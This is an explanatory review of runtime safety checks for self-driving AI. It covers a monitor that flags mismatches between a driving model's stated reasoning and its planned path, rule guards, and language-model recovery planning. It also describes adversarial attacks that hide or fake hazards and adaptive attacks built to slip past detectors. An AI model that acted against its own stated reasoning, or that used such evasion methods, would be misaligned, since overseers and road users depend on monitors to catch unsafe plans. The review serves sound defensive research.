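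Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images. It then missed 16% of images with real hazards on the road, such as lost cargo, and 2% of images taken at night. It caught every image with simulated raindrops on the lens but missed 35% of real rainy scenes. At ten images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, although in practice the alarms would tend to cluster.

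Unfamiliar images cause more perception errors, but the link is weak. The researchers trained a network to label every pixel in an image, using the same familiar streets, and tested it on Indian roads. When they kept only the quarter of the Indian images that the detector rated most familiar, the network's accuracy score rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The detector classed essentially all the Indian images as unfamiliar, so a car that stopped at every alarm could not drive there.

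The study did not connect the detector to a driving model, so it does not show how often an unfamiliar image leads to a dangerous plan.

### When the stated reason and the path disagree

*Drive the Thoughts* tests a monitor that checks whether a model's actions match those it describes. The test uses Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It covers 150 pairs of reasons and paths from simulated drives.

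A third of the written reasons were unreliable, usually because they described something that was not there. One was to keep distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Only 16 of the 42 reasons for changing lanes were reliable.

The path did not match the reason in 26 of the 100 pairs with a reliable reason. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, though most mismatches are harmless.

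The monitor uses a language model to check whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. When the model received only the path's coordinates, it raised many false alarms, because a car following a bend seems to be moving sideways. The researchers therefore added the path's distance from the centre of the lane, taken from a detailed map. With this addition, the best language model caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, up from 18, and its false alarms fell from 15 to four.

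The researchers then compared the monitor with two checks that do not use the stated reason. One is a rule that raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. The other flags images that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. They collected 15 more unsafe paths from hazardous scenes.

| Check | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | Safe paths flagged, of 91 | Unsafe paths flagged in hazardous scenes, of 15 |
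|---|---|---|---|
| Reason compared with path | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Two-second distance rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar images | 3 | 16 | 1 |

The numbers are small, but many unsafe plans seem to start from images that look normal. The distance rule also did badly, though it is much cruder than the guard or Argus. It ignores the planned path, so it raises an alarm for a vehicle the car is about to steer around.

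The comparison favours the reasoning monitor because people had already removed the unreliable reasons. The full set of 150 pairs included 17 unsafe paths, eight of which came with an unreliable reason. If the model's reason wrongly describes a lane as clear and its path enters that lane, the two agree, so there is no mismatch for the monitor to flag.

Some of the language models are also too slow. One typically took about 4 seconds to check a plan and another about 30, while Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. A faster type of model took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. The tests used only recorded plans, so they do not show that acting on the monitor's alarms would prevent a crash.

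### How much depended on perception

Comparing Argus using cameras with Argus using true positions gives the most direct measure of how much a check depends on perception. Averaged over the three drivers, Bench2Drive success was 15.3% without Argus, 37.1% with Argus using cameras and 45.2% with Argus using true positions, so the camera version achieved nearly three quarters of the gain seen with true positions. The two versions differ by eight percentage points on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues report a difference of only four because their average includes the long routes, where every version scored zero.

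Perception mattered most for stop signs and red lights. Argus eliminated these violations when it had the true positions of objects, but only about halved them when it used cameras. It prevented about half of collisions with cameras and still less than 60% with true positions, so most of the remaining collisions must have had another cause, such as a wrong prediction of how someone would move or a response that came too late.

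A rule-based alarm that relies on the planner's own perception cannot respond to an object the planner has not detected, because it has no predicted path for that object. Xiong and colleagues found that between 11% and 21% of collisions on nuScenes, depending on the planner, involved such an object. RiskMonitor could sometimes still recognise the danger from the planner's internal features, but it caught fewer of these collisions than of those with detected objects.

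Nobody has separated the guard's failures into those caused by perception and those caused by the rules. The guard still failed on 56 of 300 runs on the changed routes, and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not report how many of those involved an obstacle that both the model and the radar missed. Its successes show that a check can work when the learned driver's perception fails, if the check reads a sensor directly and tests for something simpler. Rules were most effective when the available data already showed a solid obstacle on the path or the edge of the road and the learned driver had not acted on it. They helped much less when the car had badly predicted the movements of other road users.

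## Whether stopping is enough once a check objects

Rejecting a dangerous path can prevent a crash, but it does not give the car a safe way to continue. In an October 2026 study, a rule check that braked the car when it rejected a path cut a learned driving system's collisions by nearly four fifths, but the system completed slightly fewer routes successfully. Adding a better estimate of the scene and a search for other manoeuvres raised the success rate well above that of the unchecked system, though the extra manoeuvres brought back some of the collisions.

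### After the car stops

Suppose a van blocks the lane and the learned driver plans a path into it. A check rejects the path and the car stops. The cameras still show almost the same scene, so the driver will probably propose almost the same path, and the check will reject it again. The car then waits until the van leaves or the simulator ends the run.

A check raises the success rate only if the driver gets going again often enough after being stopped. Suppose that a check blocks one plan on each of 50 routes out of 100, and that 30 of those plans would have caused a crash and 20 were good. If the driver gets going again after a share r of these stops, the check gains 30r successes and loses 20(1 − r).

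| Share of stops the driver recovers from | Crashes turned into successes | Successes turned into stalls | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| 40% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 20% | 6 | 16 | −10 |

The check prevents 30 crashes in every row, so a lower success rate does not mean it failed to make the car safer. But a stopped car can also be a hazard. A "minimal risk condition" is the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue, usually by slowing, pulling over or stopping. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out that this approach assumes that less motion means less risk and that surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) also warns that stopping alone may not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

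Most runtime checks do not address what happens after they detect a problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that designs based on Sha's Simplex architecture mainly test local safety, such as whether the car will hit something, rather than whether it can still complete its journey. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that tests report how often a system recovers as well as how often it raises false alarms.

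### How AutoAgent0 finds another path

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that adds recovery planning to an existing driver without retraining it. The system first refines its estimate of the scene by comparing detected objects with lidar data. It looks for objects with little lidar support and for solid shapes that match no detected object. If a disagreement persists, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can use the camera image to decide whether to keep the object.

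The system then tests the driver's proposed paths with fixed rules. Each path receives a score:

G × (5T + 5P + 2K) / 12

G is zero if the path leads to a predicted collision, ends off the road or comes too close to a pedestrian; otherwise it is usually 1. T is 1 if the path leaves enough time before a possible collision, and K is 1 if it ends near the centre of a lane. P measures progress relative to driving at 5 metres per second. The system accepts a path that scores at least 0.43.

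A path that stays in lane and makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test because of another vehicle still passes the overall check, with a score of 7/12 (0.58). If the other road user is a pedestrian, G is zero and the path fails. Stopping in the lane also scores 0.58, so the system needs a separate test for a car that has been blocked for too long.

If no path passes, the vision-language model receives front-camera images, the route instruction and the reason for the rejection. It chooses from a library of 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing, changing lane and borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle. Ordinary software turns the choice into many specific paths. To pass on the left, for example, it varies the sideways movement between 0.4 and 4 metres. The rules test these paths, and the car follows the best one that passes. If none passes, the model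 can choose again given the new rejection, and the car brakes if the search fails.

In one example, a vehicle blocked the lane and Anthropic's Opus 5 tried to pass on the right. When that failed, it reversed the car to make room, tried the right side again and completed the route. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, kept misjudging how the vehicle was moving and where there was room. Its run ended with a collision and a timeout.

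### What each part contributed

The researchers added the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned driver that uses six cameras. They tested each version on Fail2Drive's 100 pairs of routes, and the table shows results averaged over the standard and changed routes.

| Version | Success rate | Driving score | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 66.5 | 0.445 |
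| With rule checking | 60.0% | 69.1 | 0.095 |
| With a better scene estimate as well | 74.0% | 76.0 | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 80.0 | 0.145 |
| Full system with the simulator's true scene | 90.3% | 81.4 | 0.110 |

Rule checking alone prevented most collisions, but too many of the cars it stopped never finished. A better scene estimate raised the success rate by 14 points and nearly halved the remaining collisions, even though the fallback was still to brake. With the better estimate, the system missed fewer road users and reacted to fewer objects that were not there.

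Recovery planning raised the success rate by another 9.4 points, but collisions nearly tripled, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. On 100 routes, that is about nine more successes and nine or ten more collisions. The full system still had two thirds fewer collisions than SparseDriveV2 alone, so it was an improvement on having no check. Whether it was better than braking depends on how severe the extra collisions were, which the reported figures do not show.

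The last row only partly supports the researchers' claim that perception is the main remaining bottleneck. With the true scene, the failure rate fell from 16.6% to 9.7%, so more than half of the failures remained, as did about three quarters of the collisions. Some of these failures probably come from the manoeuvres themselves, since the library doesn't have a suitable one for every tight space.

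A second experiment kept the better scene estimate and varied how the system chose a manoeuvre.

| Response when no path passes | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random manoeuvre | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Manoeuvre chosen by the model | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Model's choice, with a search for the best distances and speeds | 77.3% | 0.200 |
| As above, with up to three attempts | 77.3% | 0.125 |
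| Up to three attempts, with the reasons for each rejection | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Random manoeuvres did worse than braking on both measures, so having more manoeuvres available is not enough. The largest gain came from giving the model the reasons for earlier rejections, which added 6.1 points over the same number of attempts without them. This version also barred the model from repeating a type of manoeuvre that had just failed, which may explain some of the gain.

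The choice of model mattered less than having recovery planning at all. The success rate was 80.5% with Qwen3.5-9B and 83.4% with both Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had the fewest collisions of the models, at 0.125 per route, but braking alone had fewer.

### Setting how cautious the check should be

The researchers also varied the score a path needed to pass, using the full system on 34 routes.

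| Score needed | Successful routes, of 34 | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

At the strictest setting there were no collisions, but 12 of the 34 runs timed out. The scoring formula causes some of this stalling. To score 0.84, an otherwise perfect path needs a progress value of about 0.62, which corresponds to an average speed of about 3 metres per second. The check therefore rejects a path that creeps carefully past an obstacle, and may make the car brake instead.

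The figures are too noisy to show which setting is best. Raising the required score from 0.43 to 0.45 hardly changes which paths pass, yet collisions rose from two to five. The effect is clearer at the extremes, where a very lenient check allowed more crashes, a very strict one caused more stalls, and both lowered the success rate.

A check can soften this trade-off by being strict only when the driver is likely to be wrong. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) adjusts how strict a safety filter is according to the driver's confidence. In preliminary tests with small-scale racing cars, the adjusted filter matched the most permissive fixed filter's lap times in familiar conditions and the strictest one's safety in unfamiliar conditions. This approach needs a confidence measure that falls when the driver is about to fail, and not every measure does. In one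 of AutoAgent0's traces, SparseDriveV2's uncertainty did not last long enough to trigger braking, and the car hit a pedestrian.

### Comparison with other runtime methods

The researchers also compared AutoAgent0 with six other runtime methods on SparseDriveV2. They ran the comparison on 80 pairs of routes and used the other 20 to calibrate one of the methods. Four of the methods use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead and picks the best controls that satisfy a set of constraints. The two versions of AESOP combine MPC with a language model.

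| Method | Response to danger | Success, standard | Success, changed | Average success | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | None | 75.0% | 52.5% | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| RSS | Brakes | 66.2% | 45.0% | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| MPC, speed only | Changes speed on the planned path | 55.0% | 42.5% | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| MPC, speed and steering | Changes speed and path | 65.0% | 47.5% | 56.3% | 62.7 |
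| Uncertainty monitor | Slows, then stops | 60.0% | 32.5% | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| AESOP | Language model chooses whether and where to stop | 52.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 51.0 |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | Language model chooses a manoeuvre | 62.5% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 62.6 |
| AutoAgent0 | Searches for a manoeuvre | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 80.7 |

Every method except AutoAgent0 lowered the average success rate. RSS, the set of safe-distance rules from Mobileye, lowered it by 8.2 points but raised the driving score by 2.8, presumably because a stalled car earned more partial credit than it would have by crashing. The RSS settings were not extreme, since at 10 metres per second behind a car moving at the same speed they require a gap of about 23 metres, or slightly more than two seconds.

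Adding steering did not solve the problem either. MPC with steering had a higher success rate than MPC with speed control alone but a lower driving score, and the researchers suspect that unsafe sideways movements caused new collisions. AESOP improved by 12.5 points when it could use AutoAgent0's manoeuvres. According to *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), AESOP's original planner heads for a predefined fallback position, which is little help if the obstacle is somewhere unexpected.

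The researchers drove each route only once per method. RSS had 13 fewer successes than SparseDriveV2 alone in 160 runs, and some of that difference could be chance. AutoAgent0 had 32 more, which chance is unlikely to explain.

The comparison also restricted the other methods, which could replace the driver's path only with one that scored higher under AutoAgent0's formula. A plan to stop loses most of its progress points, so it could score higher only if the formula also penalized the original path. In one example, RSS proposed braking when animals crossed the road, but the driver's plan scored higher and the car hit the animals. The results therefore do not show how RSS would have performed if its braking commands had always been carried out. It might have prevented more crashes, but it might also have stalled more often.

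### Why the five-rule guard gained from braking

The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues can only restrict commands, yet it raised TransFuser v6's success rate on changed routes by 10.6 points. RSS lowered SparseDriveV2's success rate by 7.5 points on a subset of the same routes. There are several possible reasons for the difference.

One factor is the driver. TransFuser v6 succeeds on 93.3% of standard routes, compared with 74.0% for SparseDriveV2, so it is probably better at resuming after a stop. In the invented example above, changing only that ability turned a gain of 15 successes into a loss of 10.

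AutoAgent0's results with other drivers fit this explanation. The full system raised UniAD's success rate on changed routes from 27.6% to 69.0%, and SparseDriveV2's from 52.7% to 81.0%. BridgeDrive, which shares TransFuser v6's perception network, improved only from 75.0% to 85.3%. That gain is almost the same as the guard's, even though AutoAgent0, unlike the guard, can look for a way round. A strong driver may therefore need much less help with recovery. Testing braking alone on BridgeDrive, or AutoAgent0 on TransFuser v6, would check this directly, but nobody has tried either.

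Sensing also matters. The guard can use radar to brake for solid obstacles that TransFuser v6 has not recognised. In AutoAgent0's ablation, a better scene estimate turned a 3.4-point loss relative to SparseDriveV2 alone into a 10.6-point gain, without any recovery manoeuvres. A check that falls back on braking can therefore help a weaker driver too, if it detects what is on the road accurately. But sensing cannot be the whole explanation, because RSS lowered the success rate even with the same improved object detector.

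The guard's collision rule also considers only obstacles on the driver's planned path, whereas RSS considers the distance to each detected road user and so could stop needlessly more often. This explanation is weaker because the speed-only version of MPC also kept to the planned path and did even worse than RSS.

Unlike RSS, AutoAgent0's rule check can also reject the driver's first choice and use another of its paths. SparseDriveV2 scores many candidate paths, and the system considers the 30 highest-ranked ones along with some others, braking only if all of them fail. Having these alternatives probably contributed to the gain from a better scene estimate, but it cannot explain the guard's success, because the guard only edits the command for one path. The driver and the quality of the scene estimate are the better-supported explanations.

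### Delays of several seconds

Opus 5 typically took 4.2 seconds to answer a request for a recovery manoeuvre. The simulator paused during the wait, but a real car travelling at 30 km/h would cover 35 metres in that time.

A real car could brake first and then ask for help. The system made 60 recovery requests in a sample of 12 routes, or five per route on average, so waiting for answers would have added roughly 20 seconds to each route. Waiting may be acceptable behind a parked van but not in the middle of a junction. A gap in oncoming traffic could also close before the answer arrived. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show that the car would be protected during such a delay, and that a real car would need a separate safety system running all the time.

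Recovery can work without a language model. Argus, the system that hands control to a rule-based driver, finds a way around stationary obstacles by searching a map of one-metre squares. Wang and colleagues report that its recovery component takes about 12 milliseconds. They tested the parts separately on ten routes with VAD as the learned driver. Making the rule-based driver slow down for more kinds of hazard eliminated collisions but left 1.2 stalls per kilometre, and five of the ten routes succeeded. Adding the search eliminated the stalls and raised the number of successful routes to six. One extra route is weak evidence for a higher success rate, but average route completion also rose from 73% to 93%.

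The search treats obstacles as fixed, so it cannot distinguish a broken-down lorry from one waiting at a light. Huang and colleagues use a small language model to make such distinctions, but their system, ROSE-Drive, does not wait for the model's output before each action. During a merge, a written routine can control the speed while the learned driver continues to steer. The routine keeps that control until there is evidence that the learned driver can carry on.

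They developed the system partly on Fail2Drive, but kept the 36 long routes of the Longest6 benchmark for testing. On those routes, the learned model AutoMoT alone had a driving score of 25, and the final system scored 52. This supports combining a learned driver with other ways to proceed, though the driving score does not separate better recovery from generally better driving.

### The added detectors

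AutoAgent0 also has two detectors that SparseDriveV2 lacks, one for pedestrians and one for stationary obstacles. The researchers trained them on 1,831 and 2,520 frames generated in CARLA, with labels from the simulator, according to the appendix to *AutoAgent0*. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenario definitions or objects, but the appendix does not specify which objects appeared in the frames or whether any came from the benchmark.

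The system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, but if the training frames included the benchmark's animals, those animals were no longer unfamiliar. If the frames did not include them, the result would be impressive, because Gerstenecker and colleagues found that earlier detectors often missed compact animals such as pigs. The researchers did not test how much the added detectors contributed. The rules also use an accurate map of the lanes, which a real car would have to obtain and keep up to date.

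Results from another benchmark suggest that the added detectors do not explain the whole gain. The researchers ran 280 scenarios without either detector on NavSafe-∞, which uses photorealistic closed-loop scenes. Recovery planning raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% and DiffusionDrive's from 21.0% to 52.3%, but both systems still failed in more than a third of the scenarios. SparseDriveV2's comfort score, the share of driving without harsh acceleration or turning, fell from 93.4% to 76.0%.

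## Whether checks hold when someone attacks the inputs

A runtime check can protect a car under attack if the attack leaves the check's data intact. If the attack corrupts those data too, the check may fail to prevent a crash or may make the car brake for something that isn't there. Most published tests use attackers who ignore the check. Few checks have been put through the much harder test of an adaptive attacker, who knows about the check and designs the attack to get around it.

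### One braking rule under three kinds of attack

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary van, and a check brakes at 5 m/s² once an obstacle in the lane is within 25 metres. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it normally stops 2.5 metres short of the van.

Some attacks change the path the planner chooses but leave the check able to detect the van. DERAIL, which made planners choose dangerous paths, would be one of these if the check had its own accurate estimate of the scene. In such an attack, the planner proposes to continue at full speed, but the check still brakes at 25 metres and the car stops in time.

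Other attacks hide the hazard. If the van disappears from the check's data, the car hits it at 15 m/s. A false distance can be just as bad. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the distance model from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by altering the part of recorded video frames that showed the vehicle ahead. For vehicles within 20 metres, the strongest attack shifted the distance reading by 34 metres on average, while random noise shifted it by 0.3 metres. If an attack adds 34 metres to the van's distance, the reading never falls to 25 metres and the check never brakes. If it adds 15 metres, the check brakes at a true distance of 10 metres, and the car hits the van at about 11 m/s.

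An attacker can also make the check cause a crash by faking a hazard. If the lane is empty but the check's data show a van 20 metres ahead, the car brakes to a stop. A driver following 15 metres behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, hits the car at a relative speed of 7.5 m/s.

A check that used a separate sensor the attack did not reach would act correctly in all three cases. But with two sensors, engineers must decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If either sensor can trigger braking, an attacker can make the car brake by faking a van in one of them. Requiring both to agree prevents this, but then an attacker can keep the car from braking by hiding a real van from one. BMW's design brakes when two of three channels request it, so an attacker must fool two channels to cause or prevent braking.

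An attacker can make a real parked car seem like a hazard. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed two pieces of cardboard around a parked car. The cardboard distorted the lidar's estimates of the parked car's position and heading, so the prediction software of an approaching test car forecast that the parked car would pull out. The test car braked suddenly. Random placements produced a false prediction that posed no threat, and a placement found by trial and error stopped working when the test car approached faster. The researchers therefore computed placements that work across a range of speeds, which required full knowledge of the car's detection, tracking and prediction software.

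This attack could mislead any check that compares the plan with other vehicles' predicted movements. A check that responds only to solid objects already in the lane would ignore the parked car, but it would also respond later if a parked car did pull out.

### Emergency braking with attacked and separate data

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this braking example. OpenPilot drove a simulated car at 50 mph towards slower traffic in six scenarios. The researchers added errors to OpenPilot's perception output rather than putting patches in the simulated scene, and based the size of the errors on earlier patch studies. One attack added 10 metres to the perceived distance of the vehicle ahead when it was far away and up to 38 metres when it was close. Another changed the curvature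 of the planned path by 3%, as a patch on the road might. A third combined the two.

Each attack had 120 runs. Without any safety measures, every attacked run ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 unattacked runs. The table shows the share of accidents that each measure prevented by itself.

| Safety measure | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with the attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
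| Emergency braking with a separate sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Learned check on the controls | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Human driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |

Both versions of emergency braking used the same braking rule, so the source of the data accounted for nearly all of the difference in their results under the distance attack. The source had almost no effect under the steering attack. Emergency braking cannot steer a car back into its lane, and it helped in some runs only because the drifting car was also speeding up towards the vehicle ahead.

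Combining measures sometimes made the result worse. Against both attacks at once, the driver prevented 69.2% of accidents alone, but only 50% to 52% with emergency braking and limits on the system's acceleration and braking commands. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. However, their results suggest that the command limits caused it, because the driver prevented just 38.3% of accidents with the limits alone, and adding emergency braking improved that.

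The added errors followed a fixed pattern regardless of the checks, so the test did not include an adaptive attacker. The researchers also assumed that the separate sensor was accurate and that the attacker could not reach it. The 100% result therefore shows the value of such a sensor, but not how hard it would be to attack.

### GuardAD's rules and second requests

A check can also send a bad decision back to the driving model. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to vision-language models that choose manoeuvres such as slowing or turning. GuardAD's rules set limits that apply under given conditions. For example, if a cyclist is approaching ahead, the car must slow down or stop. The check gets facts about traffic lights and other road users from perception software, and the proposed action from the driving model.

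GuardAD scores each possible set of limits using evidence from the previous four time steps. The score is the sum of each rule's weight times the number of times the evidence satisfies that rule. The probability of a set of limits is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the only rule has a weight of 0.8, and the only alternative is no limit, which scores zero. If a cyclist approaches in all four steps, the score is 3.2 and the limit applies with a probability of 96%. If an attack hides the cyclist in one step, the probability falls only to 92%. But a false cyclist in a single step gives the limit a probability of 69%, so using past evidence can also preserve a false hazard.

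When the driving model proposes an action that breaks a limit, GuardAD uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to write an instruction, such as "only slow down or stop". It adds this instruction to the prompt and runs the same driving model again. The new action may still break a limit, because the model may not follow the instruction and still receives the altered image that may have caused the first mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also tried forcing the car to stop or slow down whenever it broke a limit. With the DriveLM model, this gave an accident rate of 28.7% on a benchmark of accident cases, compared with 35.6% for GuardAD and 64.1% with no guard. But it lowered the quality score for the model's driving decisions from 42.4 with no guard to 38.2, while GuardAD raised it to 52.2. The researchers rejected the forced version as too cautious.

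Without attacks on the inputs, GuardAD reduced the accident rate by an average of 32 percentage points across three driving models. GPT-4o estimated this rate by judging whether each model's answer would have led to an accident. It had also written the guard's instructions, which could have biased its judgement. With a second language model, Qwen-3, as the judge, the average reduction was similar, at 36 points, but DriveLM's accident rate without the guard was 81%, 17 points higher than with GPT-4o. In closed-loop CARLA tests without attacks, GuardAD raised DriveLM's success rate only from 8.5% to 12.3%.

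The rules helped most with the kinds of failure they describe. DriveLM's traffic-rule violations fell from 1,395 to 369, and failures involving sudden movements by others fell from 1,316 to 451. Other unsafe decisions fell only from 1,302 to 1,055.

The researchers then tested DriveLM under three published attacks, called CoA, ADvLM and CAD. The table gives the accident rates as judged by GPT-4o.

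| | No attack | CoA | ADvLM | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM alone | 64.1% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| DriveLM with GuardAD | 35.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 52.6% |

GuardAD lowered the accident rate by 30 to 33 percentage points under each attack, or about 31 on average. The paper's text gives an average of 23, which does not match these results. Under attack, the guarded model's accident rate was still well above its 35.6% without an attack, but below the unguarded model's 64.1% without an attack.

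GuardAD did little to reduce the harm added by the attacks. The attacks raised the accident rate by 17 to 19 points without GuardAD and by 15 to 17 points with it. Most of GuardAD's benefit under attack therefore seems to come from preventing accidents that DriveLM would have caused without an attack.

The attack results also deserve caution. In the paper's full comparison, which includes three other guards, every attack raises every accident rate by a whole number of percentage points, which would rarely happen with averages over repeated runs. None of the attacks targeted GuardAD's rules or the perception software that supplies the facts those rules use.

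### Disagreement between cameras and frames

Some checks look for signs of the attack itself. An altered image may not match the previous frame, another camera's view of the same street, or the output of a different model.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to compare images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. The network classifies each sample as normal or as one of three attacks. The first attack uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes, and the third alters pixels so that detectors find objects that do not exist.

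AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. These came from a different route than the training data but contained the same three attacks, so the result does not show whether AD² would recognise a new attack. Two methods for detecting unusual images in general caught every blurred image but none with ghost objects.

The absence of false alarms in 1,780 normal samples is also limited evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would mean a false alarm every 30 seconds on average.

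Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² against an adaptive attacker. They argue that adapting the sound or interference would require very precise signals, which background noise would disrupt. The argument is plausible, but it does not apply to the ghost objects, which an attacker adds digitally.

Sahu and colleagues also tested the attacks on two learned drivers in CARLA. Blurring every frame cut TransFuser's driving score from 100 to 0.1, and blurring about two frames a second still cut it to 36. InterFuser, whose controller applies safety limits, usually lost less of its score under attack. The researchers credit the controller, though the two drivers differ in other ways and the test used only one route.

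Even without an attack, InterFuser with the controller made so many needless stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Surprisingly, it finished the route in all six tests with ghost objects. Ghost objects do not necessarily make a learned driving system stop, perhaps because they can also disrupt its perception of real objects.

Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car switch to a backup controller when AD² detects an attack. This controller could park the car safely, but an attacker who only wants to stop the car could succeed by triggering the detector.

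### Disagreement between models

A driving system may use one model to draw boxes around objects and another to trace their outlines. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) check whether the two models agree, and treat low agreement as a possible sign of an attack. They count a match when both models give an object the same label and the two locations overlap enough. They calculate the share of each model's objects that have a match, and the agreement score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. For example, if the first model finds ten objects, the second finds eight, and six of them match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

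The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one. The best pairs of models reached 99.9% and, surprisingly, had similar designs. An attack on one model also disrupted the other, but the two then detected different false objects.

This check was tested against an adaptive attacker, who altered images to fool both models while making their outputs agree. The check's average score was 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images and 0.1 or less for attacks on a single model. The AUC was still 95%, so the check kept much of its ability to detect attacks. However, the attack still cut the first model's accuracy score from 29.8 to 1.2.

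An AUC of 95% may not be enough for a check used in a car. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images would catch half of the attacked ones. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would reduce the share caught to about 22%. At ten images a second, even a 0.1% rate would mean a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. A check could combine several frames, but errors on successive, similar images are unlikely to be independent.

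A more selective attack might also escape notice. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attack removes one pedestrian from the first model's list. The score falls only from 1 to 0.95, which is above the average for clean images. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit report that their check caught a physical patch that interfered with traffic sign detection, but their main tests used attacks that disrupted much of the image. They also found weaker pixel changes harder to detect.

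*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) found that a robot-arm consistency check that had seemed almost perfect did no better than chance against an adaptive attacker.

### Objects that vanish too suddenly

A real stop sign does not normally disappear as a car drives towards it. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to detect hidden objects. The software tracks each detected object and predicts where it should appear next. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the software runs up to ten backup detectors and looks for the object near its predicted position.

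The software uses random numbers to generate each backup detector, changing the detector's weights and scrambling small blocks of the image to match. An attacker therefore cannot know in advance exactly which detectors the patch has to fool. Wu and colleagues also built a much slower version that runs the backups all the time.

In an outdoor test, a vehicle approached a stop sign with a printed patch. Without a defence, the patch worked in every frame between 8 and 4 metres from the sign. Over the whole approach, it worked in 5.8% of frames against the version of the defence that waits for an object to vanish, and in 2.5% against the always-on version. The defence was less effective in a separate vehicle test at 20 km/h. Two patches worked 72% and 76% of the time without a defence, and about 34% of the time against the waiting version.

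In a simulated closed-loop test, both versions stopped for the attacked sign on every run at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the waiting version occasionally missed it because the car had less time to track the sign and confirm that it was missing.

Wu and colleagues tested the always-on version against adaptive attackers who knew everything except the random numbers used while the car was driving. On images of stop signs, these attackers raised the attack's success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%, which is a good result for the defence. But the study did not include an adaptive attack on the trigger that starts the backups in the waiting version. The trigger needs at least one earlier detection, so an attacker might hide the object from the start. An attacker might also shrink the object's bounding box gradually, as if the object were moving away.

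This method does not address invented objects. An object's sudden appearance would be a less reliable warning sign than its sudden disappearance, because real pedestrians often step out from behind parked cars.

### Disagreement with how vehicles move

A check can also use the physics of motion. If a car approaches a stationary van at 15 m/s, the gap should shrink by 1.5 metres every tenth of a second. The gap cannot suddenly change by 20 metres, so a reading that jumps that far is easy to reject.

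A gradual error is harder to detect. Suppose the van is stationary 40 metres ahead, but an attack makes the measured gap shrink at 5 m/s instead of 15. The readings match those for a van moving forward at 10 m/s, which is plausible. When the car reaches the van after 2.7 seconds, the measured gap is still about 27 metres, so a check that brakes at 25 metres never triggers. Detecting this attack would require an independent measurement, such as the van's speed from radar. The attacker would also need to control the reading closely from frame to frame, which is much more realistic for someone who can alter the camera feed than for someone with a printed patch.

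The nearest tested example is the learned check on the controls in Chen, Xiao and colleagues' experiment. A network estimates what the throttle and steering should be from the car's speed, lane position, distance to the vehicle ahead and recent controls. The check keeps a running total S of the differences between these estimates and OpenPilot's commands:
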